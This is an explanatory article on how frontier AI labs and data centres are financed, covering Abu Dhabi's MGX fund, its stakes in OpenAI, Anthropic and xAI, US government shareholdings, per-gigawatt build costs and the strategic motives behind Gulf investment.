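# State funding of frontier AI companies and data centres, and the role of the United Arab Emirates

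## How frontier AI is paid for and the ways a state can take part

State funding of frontier AI is the money, credit, land and tax relief that governments and the investment firms they control provide to the companies that build the most capable AI models and to the data centres where those models run. There are few such companies, known as frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The two most prominent states so far are Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven monarchies that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the United States. Abu Dhabi holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which absorbed xAI in early 2026) through an investment firm called MGX. The United States has taken shares in dozens of companies since 2025, but its officials have so far only talked about taking shares in a frontier lab.

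### What a lab buys

Anthropic offers the clearest view of a lab's spending because in October 2026 it became the first standalone lab to publish its accounts, ahead of a stock-market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported revenue of $16.3bn in the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $693m, so running the company cost about $17bn. Just over half of that, $8.95bn, went on compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power used to train models and run them for customers. Another $3.2bn went on sales, marketing and partnerships, mostly as fees to partners such as the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's Claude models. The remaining $5bn or so covered salaries and everything else. The staff is small for such sums. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives revenue per employee of $6.6m over twelve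 months, which implies between 5,000 and 5,700 people.

Most of a lab's spending on compute earns nothing at first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute costs at $2.4bn for serving customers and $5.9bn or more for training, research and internal use. A lab pays to develop a model well before customers pay to use it, and it has to book the capacity even earlier, twelve to eighteen months ahead in Anthropic's case. Booking this far ahead leads to very large commitments. Mint counted $900.9bn of long-term purchase commitments and leases in the later version of Anthropic's prospectus, mostly for compute, with about half due by 2030. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33bn. The company must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said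 that misjudging growth by a year could bankrupt it.

The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141bn and still had $131bn of it. The company needed that cash to back its orders for chips, not to cover past losses.

### The price of a gigawatt

Builders measure the size of AI data centres by electrical power, now usually in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly what a million American homes use. At a conference in Berlin in October 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the price of one gigawatt of data centre capacity at $50bn. His figure included land, power, the building, computing equipment, networking, storage and cooling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*.

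Huang sells the most expensive part, so his figure needs checking. In June, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein had added up the cost of each part of a 1 GW site and reached about $47bn, as 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* One rack of Nvidia's newest servers costs about $9.1m and draws 220 kilowatts. Racks use about 78% of a site's power, so a 1 GW site can power about 3,557 of them, which cost $32bn in total. Land, buildings, and electrical and mechanical plant add $15bn.

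*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2025, gives a lower estimate of about $30bn per gigawatt of total site power. Its figure per gigawatt of server power is higher, at $44bn, because cooling and other overheads use some of the site's electricity. Bernstein's $47bn is for total site power, so the comparable Epoch AI figure is $30bn. Bernstein attributes a rise of about 17% to Nvidia's move from one generation of servers to the next, which accounts for part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the mix of sites in Epoch AI's database. Fifty billion dollars per gigawatt is a fair round figure for a site full of the newest Nvidia machines, but too high for one with older or cheaper chips.

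Nearly all of this money is spent up front. Bernstein puts electricity for a gigawatt at about $1.3bn a year, even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and staff costs are negligible. Depreciation, the yearly loss of value as the equipment ages, comes to $7.9bn if everything lasts six years. Epoch AI estimates that a site with a gigawatt of server capacity costs $8.5bn a year in total, rising to about $13bn if the servers last only three years. Cheap power, which a country with plenty of gas or sun can offer, therefore lowers the total only modestly. A builder most needs capital from someone who can bear the risk that the chips age quickly.

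### Why venture capital ran short

Venture capital, the usual source of money for young technology companies, comes in much smaller sums than frontier data centres need. The median American "Series A", the first sizeable round after seed funding, was $17.4m in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). One gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs as much as nearly 2,900 such rounds. All American rounds from seed to Series E in the first nine months of 2026 came to $187bn, which would pay for fewer than four gigawatts.

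OpenAI and Anthropic have together raised more than that. AI companies worldwide raised $495.5bn from January to September 2026, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to figures from the data firm CB Insights in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). OpenAI ($132bn) and Anthropic ($95bn) took 46% of it. Totals differ between data firms: Dealroom counted $416.6bn by 1 July, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), while CB Insights' numbers imply about $392bn for the same half-year.

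Very few investors can provide sums this large. The big cloud companies were the first to do so. Google has invested about $23bn in Anthropic and Amazon about $18bn, and both sell it computing power. But their own construction is using up their cash. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders provide additional money. In one arrangement, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35bn.

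That leaves investors that have very large pools of money and don't need it back soon, and states own several of the largest. But MGX's $49bn AI fund, one of the biggest ever when it announced the close in July 2026, would be enough to build only about one gigawatt of data centre capacity. State money can determine whether a particular funding round or site goes ahead, but on these figures it cannot fund the whole build-out.

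### Rounds, valuations and votes

A private company raises money in rounds, in which it sells newly issued shares to investors at an agreed price. The pre-money valuation is the value the parties put on the company before the investment, and the post-money valuation is that value plus the cash raised. An investment divided by the post-money valuation gives the share of the company it bought. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65bn at a post-money valuation of $965bn (Your AI Reference, 2026; PitchBook, 2026), so the investors in that round together bought 65/965, or 6.7%, of the company.

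When a company sells new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of it, which is called dilution. A holder with 1% of Anthropic before the round had 0.93% after it but was no poorer, since 1% of $900bn and 0.93% of $965bn are both about $9bn. Dilution costs existing owners money only when the company sells new shares too cheaply or gives them away, which matters for any plan to give shares to a government.

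Headline ownership percentages are hard to interpret for two reasons. Investors often promise money in stages (Google has committed a further $20bn to Anthropic if the company meets performance targets), so the sum announced may exceed the sum paid. Companies also owe shares they have not yet issued, for instance to holders of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that when Anthropic's stock closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.3tn counting only existing shares and $1.8tn "fully diluted", which includes shares still to be issued. The same holding is a noticeably smaller percentage of the company on the fully diluted count.

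A share normally carries economic rights, a claim on the company's profits and value, and voting rights, a say in choosing directors and approving major decisions. Lawyers can separate them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out several classes of stock:

- Class A, the kind on public sale, has full economic rights and one vote per share.
- Class N has the same economic rights and no votes, except where the law requires them. Its holders are mainly strategic business partners.
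- Class F is a single share for a company that the seven founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no economic rights at all.
- Class T, also without economic rights, lets a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company choose a majority of the board.
- Class E, for employees, has no economic rights and votes on a few limited matters.

The founders own only about 10% of the company by value. A Class N investor could own as much and have almost no vote. The percentage of a lab that a state fund buys therefore shows roughly what the fund stands to earn, but very little about what it can decide. By contrast, a golden share lets a government veto certain company decisions without owning much of the company. The US government has one in U.S. Steel.

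### The forms state participation takes

| Form | Who pays | Who receives | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a lab | A state fund or similar investor | The lab, or an earlier shareholder who sells | Part of the company's future value, and votes if the shares carry them |
| Money in a data-centre venture | A state fund, usually beside private partners | The company that builds and owns the site | Part of the income from tenants |
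| Hosting a campus on home soil | Local state-linked firms and their foreign partners | The builders and tenants, who gain land and power | Compute inside its borders |
| Grants turned into shares | Taxpayers, with money already set aside as subsidy | The company | Ownership where it would otherwise have made a gift |
| Loans, guarantees and tax credits | Taxpayers: at once for a loan, through lost revenue for a tax credit, only on default for a guarantee | The builder and its lenders | Construction it wants, sometimes interest or a fee, usually no shares |
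| Shares given by the companies | Existing shareholders, through dilution | The government or a public fund | Ownership for no outlay |

Most of these forms of state participation already exist. MGX has bought shares in labs and is a partner in a campus in France with the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the AI company Mistral. The UAE hosts its own campus, which depends on American chips and therefore on export licences, the US government's permission to send such items abroad. The US government converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake. Tax relief may be the least visible form. Most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, so Epoch AI's cost model sets that tax at zero. At an illustrative rate of 6%, the tax on $30bn of servers would be $1.8bn.

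AI companies could give the state shares, but nobody has reported a signed agreement to do so. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report in July 2026 that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. *‘Maybe I should do it’* (Mint, 2026) adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested other leading labs contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund, so that the public would share in the gains. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852bn, a 5% stake is worth about $43bn, and existing shareholders would bear that cost.

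### Who the investor is

Press reports tend to call every government-linked investor "the state", but the kind of body that holds the shares varies a good deal. When Washington takes a stake, the government itself holds the shares, and it also writes the rules for the companies it partly owns. Congress normally approves US government spending, and it authorised the bank rescues of 2008. But Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, complained to CBS News that the current administration had built its portfolio without any legislation (*The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*).

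Mubadala, which manages $385bn for Abu Dhabi, is a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a state. It is a separate legal entity from the government and invests for a return. G42, by contrast, is an Abu Dhabi AI company that operates like a private firm. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

MGX combines all of these. Mubadala and G42 are its founding partners and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it, but the money in its latest fund came from other sovereign funds in the region, pension funds and large institutions, according to Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. Dina finds MGX closer to a global asset manager than to a traditional Gulf fund. Some of the capital behind an MGX purchase may therefore belong to foreign pensioners, even though a serving security official chairs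 the firm. "State-linked investor" is the safer term for such a firm because it covers any investor that a government or its rulers own or direct, whether or not it is formally a sovereign wealth fund.

### Chronology, 2024 to December 2026

- **2024:** Abu Dhabi sets up MGX.
- **January 2025:** OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX announce Stargate, a programme of data centres in the United States.
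- **May 2025:** G42, OpenAI and other American partners announce Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi.
- **August 2025:** The US government agrees to take its stake in Intel.
- **January to March 2026:** MGX joins funding rounds at xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX merges with xAI in a deal that PitchBook (2026) puts at $250bn.
- **July 2026:** MGX announces on the 1st that it has closed its $49bn fund. Reports of OpenAI's 5% talks with Washington follow a day later.
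- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq, raising more than $107bn with private placements included, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).
- **About 1 December 2026:** CBS News reports that the US government holds stakes in 41 companies and that President Trump is weighing one in Nvidia.

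## Why governments put money into AI

Abu Dhabi has capital, gas and sun, but it depends on American companies for advanced chips. The United States controls the supply of those chips and wants help paying for its own data centres. Officials on both sides give several reasons for the deals between them and seldom say which matter most. Their conduct is a better guide, because each reason predicts something different. For the UAE the reasons and predictions are roughly these:

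| Reason | What a government acting on it would do |
|---|---|
| Income after oil | Build at home and sell computing or AI services abroad |
| Access to chips and models | Tie its money to chip sales and sites, even at a modest return |
| A closer security tie to Washington | Back projects that American firms and officials depend on, and keep its distance from China |
| Financial return | Buy into competing labs, bring in outside investors, sell some holdings |
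| Influence over a key technology | Seek votes or board seats and keep them |

### Income after oil

Energy now accounts for less than a quarter of the UAE's GDP, according to its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba (2026), in *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*. He presented the country's exit from OPEC, the oil exporters' group, as a move into a new club built on AI. However, oil's share of government income can differ a good deal from energy's share of GDP. The exit should also bring in more oil money, which Al Otaiba expects the UAE to reinvest, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's money man pledges accelerated US investment*. In the short run, the UAE's plan to move beyond oil therefore relies on selling more oil.

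It is less clear what would replace the oil. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, says that data centres in Abu Dhabi could serve nearly four billion people, from Singapore to Milan, without noticeable delay. *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO* (Reddy, 2026) also reports his view that demand for inference (running finished models for users) already far exceeds supply. Yet *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that G42 has given no forecast of export revenue and named no overseas customers. The government has no official target for replacing energy exports with AI.

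The UAE is building at home, as this motive predicts, but Semafor describes the Abu Dhabi campus as largely for American hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies. If that holds, the UAE will at first earn something like rent from these companies, which will sell the AI services.

### Return or access

MGX's purchases of lab shares look like those of a fund seeking a return. It has backed three competitors, which makes sense for an investor who can't tell which will win but would make little sense for a government that wanted one lab as its partner. MGX's investment chief plays down the rivalry, saying that OpenAI leads with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's MGX talks AI investment strategy, deal access*. That division is too neat, and a capital-markets lawyer quoted in EnterpriseAM's *MGX comes back for OpenAI's latest funding round*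 (2026) called OpenAI and Anthropic a two-horse race.

The way MGX pays its people also suggests this. A television discussion on Dailymotion compared MGX to a buyout fund, whose partners earn carried interest (a cut of the profits) and whose outside investors expect returns. In October 2026 its board discussed plans to "potentially monetise" some holdings and return cash to investors early, according to the state news agency WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026). But MGX then bought more Anthropic shares at the November listing, and The National put its unrealised gain at roughly $20bn at the first day's close. The shares fell about 8.5% the following day.

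Mubadala has a longer record of selling. In 2025 it took in $38bn from its investments and put $39bn into new ones, according to its annual results. In May 2026 it raised about $1.8bn by selling shares in the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares* (2026). But the sale only reduced its holding from 77% to 73% (Mubadala, 2026). At the sale price the remaining shares are worth about $33bn, or one-twelfth of the assets Mubadala manages. A fund interested only in return would probably not keep so much in one chipmaker. GlobalFoundries makes classified chips for the American military, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists the investment as evidence that Washington can trust the UAE with technology.

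The actions of G42 and the Emirati government show the search for access most clearly. In May 2025 the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The commitment covers data centres and does not mention shares in labs.

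Emirati officials had been lobbying for chips since the last two years of the Biden administration, and in July 2026 Washington eased its rules enough for G42 to buy them freely for at least nine months. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, adds that G42 plans to become an American company owned mostly by American investors, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. If they are right, Abu Dhabi is prepared to give up majority ownership of its main AI company, which is easier to explain by access to chips than by financial return.

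Spending on American data centres fits both motives. MGX is the largest shareholder in Aligned Data Centers, an American operator that an investor group agreed to buy for $40bn, according to Kruppa and Gardizy's *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers*. The stake should earn rent, and it also puts Emirati money into the kind of site the 2025 agreement calls for. MGX allocates about 70% of its capital to North America, according to PYMNTS's *MGX Pursues AI Infrastructure Investments With $49 Billion Fund*, which took the figure from the firm's strategy page. That doesn't do much to show which motive matters more, because most of the leading AI companies are American and any large AI fund would lean the same way.

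Anthropic is a better test of whether the UAE invests in AI mainly to obtain chips or for growth, because in 2025 the lab defended strict limits on chip exports, which annoyed Nvidia and Microsoft. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026) recalled that stance when MGX joined the lab's May 2026 round. The UAE was lobbying at the time for looser limits. A government investing mainly to obtain chips would be unlikely to fund a lab that argued for withholding them, whereas a fund looking for growth would overlook the disagreement. The purchase may have been an attempt to win Anthropic over, but a minority stake gives an investor little influence.

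Influence is harder to test as a motive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, because it had decided it needed a vehicle devoted to AI. A state that wanted only profit could have left the job to Mubadala. *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*, from the research institute Rasanah, argues that Gulf governments want soft power and an indispensable place in digital supply chains. Small stakes in three rival labs don't provide that, but hosting the computers might, because a company depends on Emirati land and power while it runs its models in Abu Dhabi.

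### Protection

In *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection* (QOSHE, 2026), Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" for the Gulf states. His precedent is Al Udeid air base, which Qatar built in the 1990s to attract American forces. The United States moved in after 2001 and came to rely on the base, which gave the Qatari emir a protector without a treaty. Cook expected AI partnerships to work similarly, because once Washington needed the Gulf to win its race with China, it would have to defend the Gulf's rulers, and their enemies would leave them alone.

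Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* called this argument untested in February 2026. It was tested on 1 March, when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. In *Data centers under fire test Gulf sovereign AI ambitions*, the investor Winston Ma counted three affected sites out of 233 in the Gulf and concluded that the system had absorbed the strike. His count predates damage to a second Bahraini site in April. In September, Amazon still could not restore its cloud services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

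American technology did not deter the attack and may have attracted it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might target, including G42. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and funds in the region against giving finance, equity, land or energy to AI firms that help Iran's enemies. That warning covers nearly every way the UAE has chosen to take part in AI.

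The war did bring the UAE closer to Washington, but the UAE gave military help first and gained access to technology afterwards, the reverse of the order Cook described. Emirati officials had lobbied against starting the war. After Iran attacked the UAE, it joined the war, flew dozens of airstrikes and intercepted missiles. The Commerce Department then gave the UAE's support for the war as one reason for easing the chip rules, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. It remains unproven whether investment in technology would bring military help in return.

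This motive should also lead the UAE to keep its distance from China, but the evidence for that is mixed. Al Otaiba told his American audience that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. Five months later, Mubadala named China, India, Japan and South Korea as countries where it plans to invest more (Rahman, 2026, *Mubadala to maintain annual investment of $39bn with Asia in focus*). The two statements are compatible, because the ambassador was talking about technology and Mubadala about capital. But the UAE has not chosen one side in everything, and Cook thinks Gulf leaders are counting on not having to.

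### What Washington wants from Gulf money

The US government has separate reasons for buying shares in American companies, which in the case of the AI labs include sharing AI's gains with citizens. It is interested in Gulf capital first because more investors competing to finance American data centres should make finance cheaper for the companies that build them. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, made a strong case for such investment, saying he did not know how the United States could win the AI race without partners who have capital and energy and reinvest "dollar for dollar" in America. The UAE Embassy displays the quotation. McGurk now advises Cisco, a supplier to the Abu Dhabi campus, so he has an interest in such partnerships.

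If the UAE builds its whole 5 GW campus, the matching promise covers at least 5 GW in the United States. At Huang's $50bn per gigawatt, that is $250bn of construction, though the UAE can meet the promise by arranging finance for the sites as well as by paying for them. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4tn in the United States over ten years, an average of $140bn a year. About a year in, Semafor, citing a business council, counted just over $100bn of announced deals, including trade as well as investment. Al Otaiba has since said the programme is ahead of its first-year targets, but EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026) noted that he did not disclose the targets or an itemised total.

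Washington's second aim is to have other countries run their AI on American technology before China can supply an alternative. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told governments at a summit in India that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic and that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology available. He offered a government programme for exporting American AI as the way to get that technology (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Abu Dhabi's location is as useful for this purpose as its money. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the new campus there in 2025, it said American cloud companies could reach nearly half the world's population from the site.

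The newest Gulf deal fits this aim well. Washington agreed in November 2026 to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Two-thirds are for American-operated data centres in Qatar and one-third for Qatar's national AI company. The announcement also refers to a 2025 economic agreement with Qatar, worth at least $1.2tn, that includes direct investment in the United States. Washington evidently sees market share and investment as linked.

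The third aim is secure supply. In January 2026 the UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates on chips, minerals, computing and energy. The US government calls it an economic security coalition, according to the energy publication MEES. This motive explains cooperation on minerals and chip supply better than it explains the campus. A government worried mainly about security of supply would not put one of the world's largest data centres within range of Iranian drones. The campus makes more sense as a way to win customers. Democrats in Congress suspect that the US president's family business with Sheikh Tahnoon is a further motive, but the White House denies any conflict of interest.

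### Public money where private money is plentiful

Strategic motives explain why a government wants to invest in AI, but not whether its money gets anything built that private investors would not have paid for. That is hard to judge because AI companies had already raised nearly twice as much by July 2026 as in the whole of 2025, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

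The usual case for public money starts from market failure, when private decisions leave a worthwhile project undone. Suppose a project costs $10bn, returns $9bn to its investors and brings $3bn of benefits to other people, such as rivals who learn from its research and firms that later hire its engineers. Investors can't charge for those benefits, so they turn the project down, although society would come out $2bn ahead. A subsidy of a little over $1bn would make the project profitable for investors, so it would get built.

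Security is one reason for governments to invest. A country may be safer with computing capacity on its own or allied soil, but no single customer will pay extra for that. Governments can also help companies coordinate on power and land. A new power line or generating station may serve many sites, but the first builder would have to pay for all of it, so each company has reason to wait for another to go first. A state can build it once and charge everyone who uses it. The Abu Dhabi campus, for example, puts many tenants on ten square miles with shared nuclear, solar and gas power.

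One objection is that the state often pays for projects that would happen anyway. If the project above returned $11bn to its investors, they would build it without a subsidy. Officials struggle to tell which projects need the money, since every builder has reason to say it does. A government that gives $1bn to each of ten sites, eight of which would have been built anyway, spends $5bn for each additional site.

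This reply is strongest against grants and tax relief. A state that buys shares at the market price gets an asset worth what it paid, so it loses little if other investors would have bought them instead. But because it pays the market price, it probably also adds little to total investment. The outside institutions that put money into MGX's AI fund could presumably have invested in AI in other ways.

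State money matters more when private investors pull back. Several AI infrastructure companies cancelled or postponed stock-market listings in October 2026 as chip shares fell sharply. A patient state fund could keep buying during such a fall, and Saudi Arabia's main fund says it measures returns in decades. MGX has less freedom to wait because it has outside investors who may want their money back early.

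Market failure therefore gives Abu Dhabi little reason to own shares in American labs, because the wider benefits of their research reach customers and competitors around the world whoever the shareholders are. It is a better reason to fund the campus at home. Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, predicts that partnerships with the labs will train local engineers and give local companies early access to new tools. It gives no figures, but these benefits would stay in the country.

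### Why the labs accept

Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national-security and moral grounds, then reversed its position. The company's computing costs help explain the change. One of its investors described its spending as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

Competition makes it harder for a lab to turn away a large fund, because the money may go to a rival instead. In October 2026 OpenAI was seeking about $30bn at a valuation above $1.4tn and wanted to finish before Anthropic's listing, since the two companies approach similar investors. MGX was among the existing shareholders in talks, according to a Reuters report, relayed by EnterpriseAM, that cited two unnamed people. MGX already owned part of both companies, so neither could keep Emirati money from its rival by declining it.

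The labs and their cloud partners also want sites for data centres. Liu and Eadicicco (2026) write in *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions* that American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI regard the Gulf's cheap energy and open land as important to their building plans. Electricity is a small part of a data centre's total cost, so the greater attraction is probably a government that can supply land, power and permission together, and customers too. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI signed four more agreements with Abu Dhabi government bodies and leading companies.

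Public discussion of these investments is mostly about what the money will do. MGX described its May 2026 investment as support for Anthropic's safety and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), more computing capacity and new products. But a lab can spend money from a share sale on any part of its business, and compute is by far Anthropic's largest cost.

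## How Abu Dhabi invests in the labs

MGX holds most of Abu Dhabi's reported stakes in frontier labs. It announces the rounds it joins, and it announced a gain after Anthropic's listing, but it has not disclosed how much it invested in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Outsiders have to estimate Abu Dhabi's holdings from the terms of the rounds, the amounts other investors paid and American disclosure rules. These sources give a usable range for Anthropic but very little for OpenAI and xAI.

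### Who owns and runs MGX

News outlets disagree on whether MGX is private or state-owned. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) calls it a private investment firm with Mubadala and G42 as partners. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls it state-owned, and the encyclopedia entry *MGX Fund Management Limited* names the Abu Dhabi government as its founder. Part of the confusion comes from the partners, because Mubadala is a state fund and G42 is formally a private company, though press reports usually describe Sheikh Tahnoon as controlling it. MGX has not published how its partners divide the ownership, so the size of the government's stake is not publicly known.

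Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. WAM (2026) lists the others who attended MGX's October board meeting. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi is MGX's chief executive. Khaldoon Al Mubarak heads Mubadala and Peng Xiao heads G42, the two founding partners of MGX. Jassem Al Zaabi has run Abu Dhabi's finance department, and Martin Edelman is an American lawyer who has long advised Abu Dhabi companies. The list may leave out directors who missed the meeting, but nobody on it obviously represents the outside investors in MGX's fund.

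Calling MGX "private" may be right about its legal form, but it is misleading about who makes the decisions, because the national security adviser chairs the board. WAM's account of the meeting covers revenue growth, future deals and cash for investors, topics any fund's board would discuss. WAM is a state news agency and would be unlikely to report a discussion of security, so the absence of one from its account proves little either way.

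### The $49bn fund

MGX Fund I closed with $49bn of commitments, $4bn above its target. In a typical private fund, the investors, called limited partners, each commit to paying a sum, and the manager asks for the cash when it finds something to buy. Limited partners pay fees and receive most of the profit, but they don't vote on individual deals. MGX has not published the fund's terms. If they follow the usual pattern, its executives and the board under Sheikh Tahnoon decide where the $49bn goes, regardless of who supplied it.

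MGX has not disclosed how much of the fund is Abu Dhabi's own money. It told The National only that investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. NDTV reports that MGX invests alongside its sponsors as well as raising outside capital, and the regional sovereign funds among its investors may include other funds that Abu Dhabi owns. Dina's description of the emirate as tapping its network "instead of writing cheques from the state" therefore probably goes too far. The published facts are consistent with an Abu Dhabi contribution of either $5bn or $30bn.

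It is also unclear which lab shares belong to the fund. MGX was buying into OpenAI well before the fund closed, and by July the fund had invested in 14 companies, but MGX did not name them in its statement. Pension funds and other outside investors will receive much of the profit on the Anthropic shares if the fund holds them, but most of it will go to Abu Dhabi if MGX bought them with its partners' money. MGX's announced gain on Anthropic is therefore an upper limit on what the emirate itself has made on Anthropic through the firm.

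MGX plans to spend around $10bn a year over the next few years and aims to have more than $100bn of assets, according to NDTV. If it spent a full year's $10bn on AI labs and nothing on data centres or chips, that would cover about 4% of the $237bn raised in the four lab funding rounds it joined between January and May 2026.

### The rounds MGX joined

The lead investor in a private round normally negotiates the price and invests one of the largest sums. Co-leads rank next, followed by the other participants. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's February round, with MGX among five co-leads (Anthropic, 2026). GIC's published investor list for the May round puts MGX lower, among 18 "significant investors" below four leads and six co-leads.

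The table shows each 2026 round at its post-money valuation. The share sold is the total for all buyers, and MGX bought part of it.

| Date | Lab | Money raised | Valuation | Share sold | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | $20bn | None announced | Unknown | Participant |
| February | Anthropic | $30bn | $380bn | 7.9% | Co-lead |
| March | OpenAI | $122bn | $852bn | 14.3% | Co-lead |
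| May | Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn | 6.7% | "Significant investor" |
| October, talks only | OpenAI | At least $30bn | About $1.43tn | About 2% | Possible anchor, with other UAE funds |
| November | Anthropic, stock-market listing | $81.3bn | About $1.5tn | About 5% | Bought more shares |

The table doesn't show how much MGX invested in any round, although the firm sometimes discloses such figures. In 2025 it announced that it had invested $2bn in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. For the labs, the amounts other investors put in give a rough idea of scale. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* collects press reports that three of the four leads in the May round, Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks, invested $2bn each. MGX was listed two tiers below them and probably invested no more than that. GIC led the February round and has invested a little over $4.5bn in Anthropic over three rounds,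 so a co-lead probably put in well below $4bn. An investor's rank in an announcement is only a guide to how much it invested, because a company may promote an investor whose name it values.

MGX's contribution to the OpenAI round has a firmer upper limit. OpenAI announced in February that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would supply $110bn. The round closed a month later at $122bn, which left about $12bn for MGX and every other investor. MGX therefore co-led the largest private round on record while supplying less than a tenth of the money, and perhaps much less. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, counts the March purchase as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, which means MGX has invested at least six times, including in the 2025 round that valued the company at $300bn.

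The October talks were about a larger sum. Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues reported for Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, that several UAE funds including MGX might form a syndicate to anchor OpenAI's next round. One person said the funds could contribute up to $10bn in total, which would buy about 0.7% of the company. OpenAI declined to comment, MGX did not respond, and the terms could still change.

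Normally an investment firm proposes terms and the company negotiates, but OpenAI presented a fixed valuation of $1.4tn, excluding the new money, when it had no lead investor yet. That is 64% above its March valuation. Existing shareholders such as MGX have a reason to accept a high price that new investors lack, because they can write up the value of the shares they already own when the round closes. The valuation would be better evidence of what OpenAI is worth if a new investor had negotiated it.

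MGX's stake in xAI has become a stake in SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, which absorbed xAI and then sold $85.7bn of shares to the public. SpaceX trains its own AI models and also rents computing capacity to others. When MGX's board discussed the investment in October, the directors noted SpaceX's growing revenue from these rentals.

### How a stake shrinks and gains value

Suppose a fund put $2bn into Anthropic in the February round. The sum is hypothetical, but the valuations are real.

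- In February the fund owns 2/380, or 0.53%, of the company.
- In May Anthropic sells $65bn of new shares at a valuation of $965bn. The old shareholders keep 900/965 of the company, about 93%, so the fund's share falls to 0.49%. That is worth about $4.7bn.
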